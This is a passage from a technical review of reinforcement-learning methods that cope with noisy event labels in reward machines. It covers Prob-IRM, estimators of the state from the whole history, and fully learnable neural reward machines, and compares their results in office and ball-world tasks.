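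In all four environments, estimating the state from the whole history gave results close to those of an agent with correct labels. The two simpler methods worked in some environments and failed in others. Li and colleagues trained the estimators for the three larger environments on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes each, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps. An estimator for the whole history must be trained for a particular automaton, so changing the rule may require a new one. A detector for individual labels is easier to reuse. In the traffic-light task, GPT-4o labelled images almost as well as a specially trained network, without any training for the task.

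Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, also updates probabilities step by step, but it has to learn the automaton as well. Their example shows that a single detection can be weak evidence. A grid of 108 cells has two coffee machines, and the agent's sensor is right 99% of the time. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has found it is only 65%, because false alarms from the other 106 cells are about half as common as correct detections.

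They tested the method in a grid-based office and in a continuous world of moving balls, using settings they had tuned on one office task. In the main tests, the sensor for the first required event was unreliable. If the agent could start with either of two events, both sensors were unreliable. When a sensor reported an event, the report was correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. With two coffee machines on 108 cells, a sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps for 80% of its reports to be correct, so these sensors were more accurate than the percentages suggest.

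| Task | Prob-IRM | Method that trusts every label | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: fetch coffee, or coffee and mail | succeeds at all three levels | succeeds only without noise | fails |
| Office: visit four places in order | succeeds at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | succeeds only without noise | fails |
| Balls: touch three colours | succeeds at all three levels | succeeds only without noise | learns more slowly |
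| Balls: touch four colours in order | succeeds at all three levels | fails even without noise | fails |

Allowing for errors thus helped in both domains. The failure without noise in the last row occurred instead because the program that infers the automaton ran out of time.

A correct automaton isn't always the best one when sensors are unreliable. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a handwritten automaton did worse than agents that had learned their own. The handwritten automaton added up small probabilities that the task was finished, which sometimes ended the run too early. The learned automaton accumulated these probabilities more slowly.

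Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, where 1 means no missed events or false alarms. The lowest score was for the forbidden square, which ends the run in failure if the agent enters it. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten automaton reached the best possible performance with these labels. A classifier may repeat the same mistake whenever the agent returns to a cell, the kind of error that misled the gold-digging robot.

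### Learning the labels and the automaton together

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, give the agent neither labels nor an automaton. A neural network converts each observation into probabilities for a set of symbols. One table gives the probability of moving from one automaton state to another for each symbol, and a second table links the states to rewards. Training adjusts the network and both tables so that the predicted rewards match the rewards the agent received. With 5 symbols and 30 states, the transition table has 5 × 30 × 30 = 4,500 entries.

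Dewidar and Umili tested their method on the same kind of grid tasks as DeepDFA, using either coordinates or 64 × 64 pixel images, with five training runs per task. It generally earned more reward than a recurrent network. Its lead was largest on tasks with forbidden items, which they attribute to the immediate penalties. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference, so the designer may not need to know the right number of states. However, they set the number of symbols to the correct value, 5, and didn't test other values.

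This method can help an agent follow a rule that nobody has written down, but it can't replace the monitor during training. The agent learns from rewards that already reflect whether it broke the rule, so something else must detect the violations. Li and colleagues likewise assume correct rewards during training, and Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded or failed. A person could judge whole runs, which is easier than labelling every step. But judging only at the end of a run brings back the problem of delay, because the agent has to work out which of its actions broke the rule.
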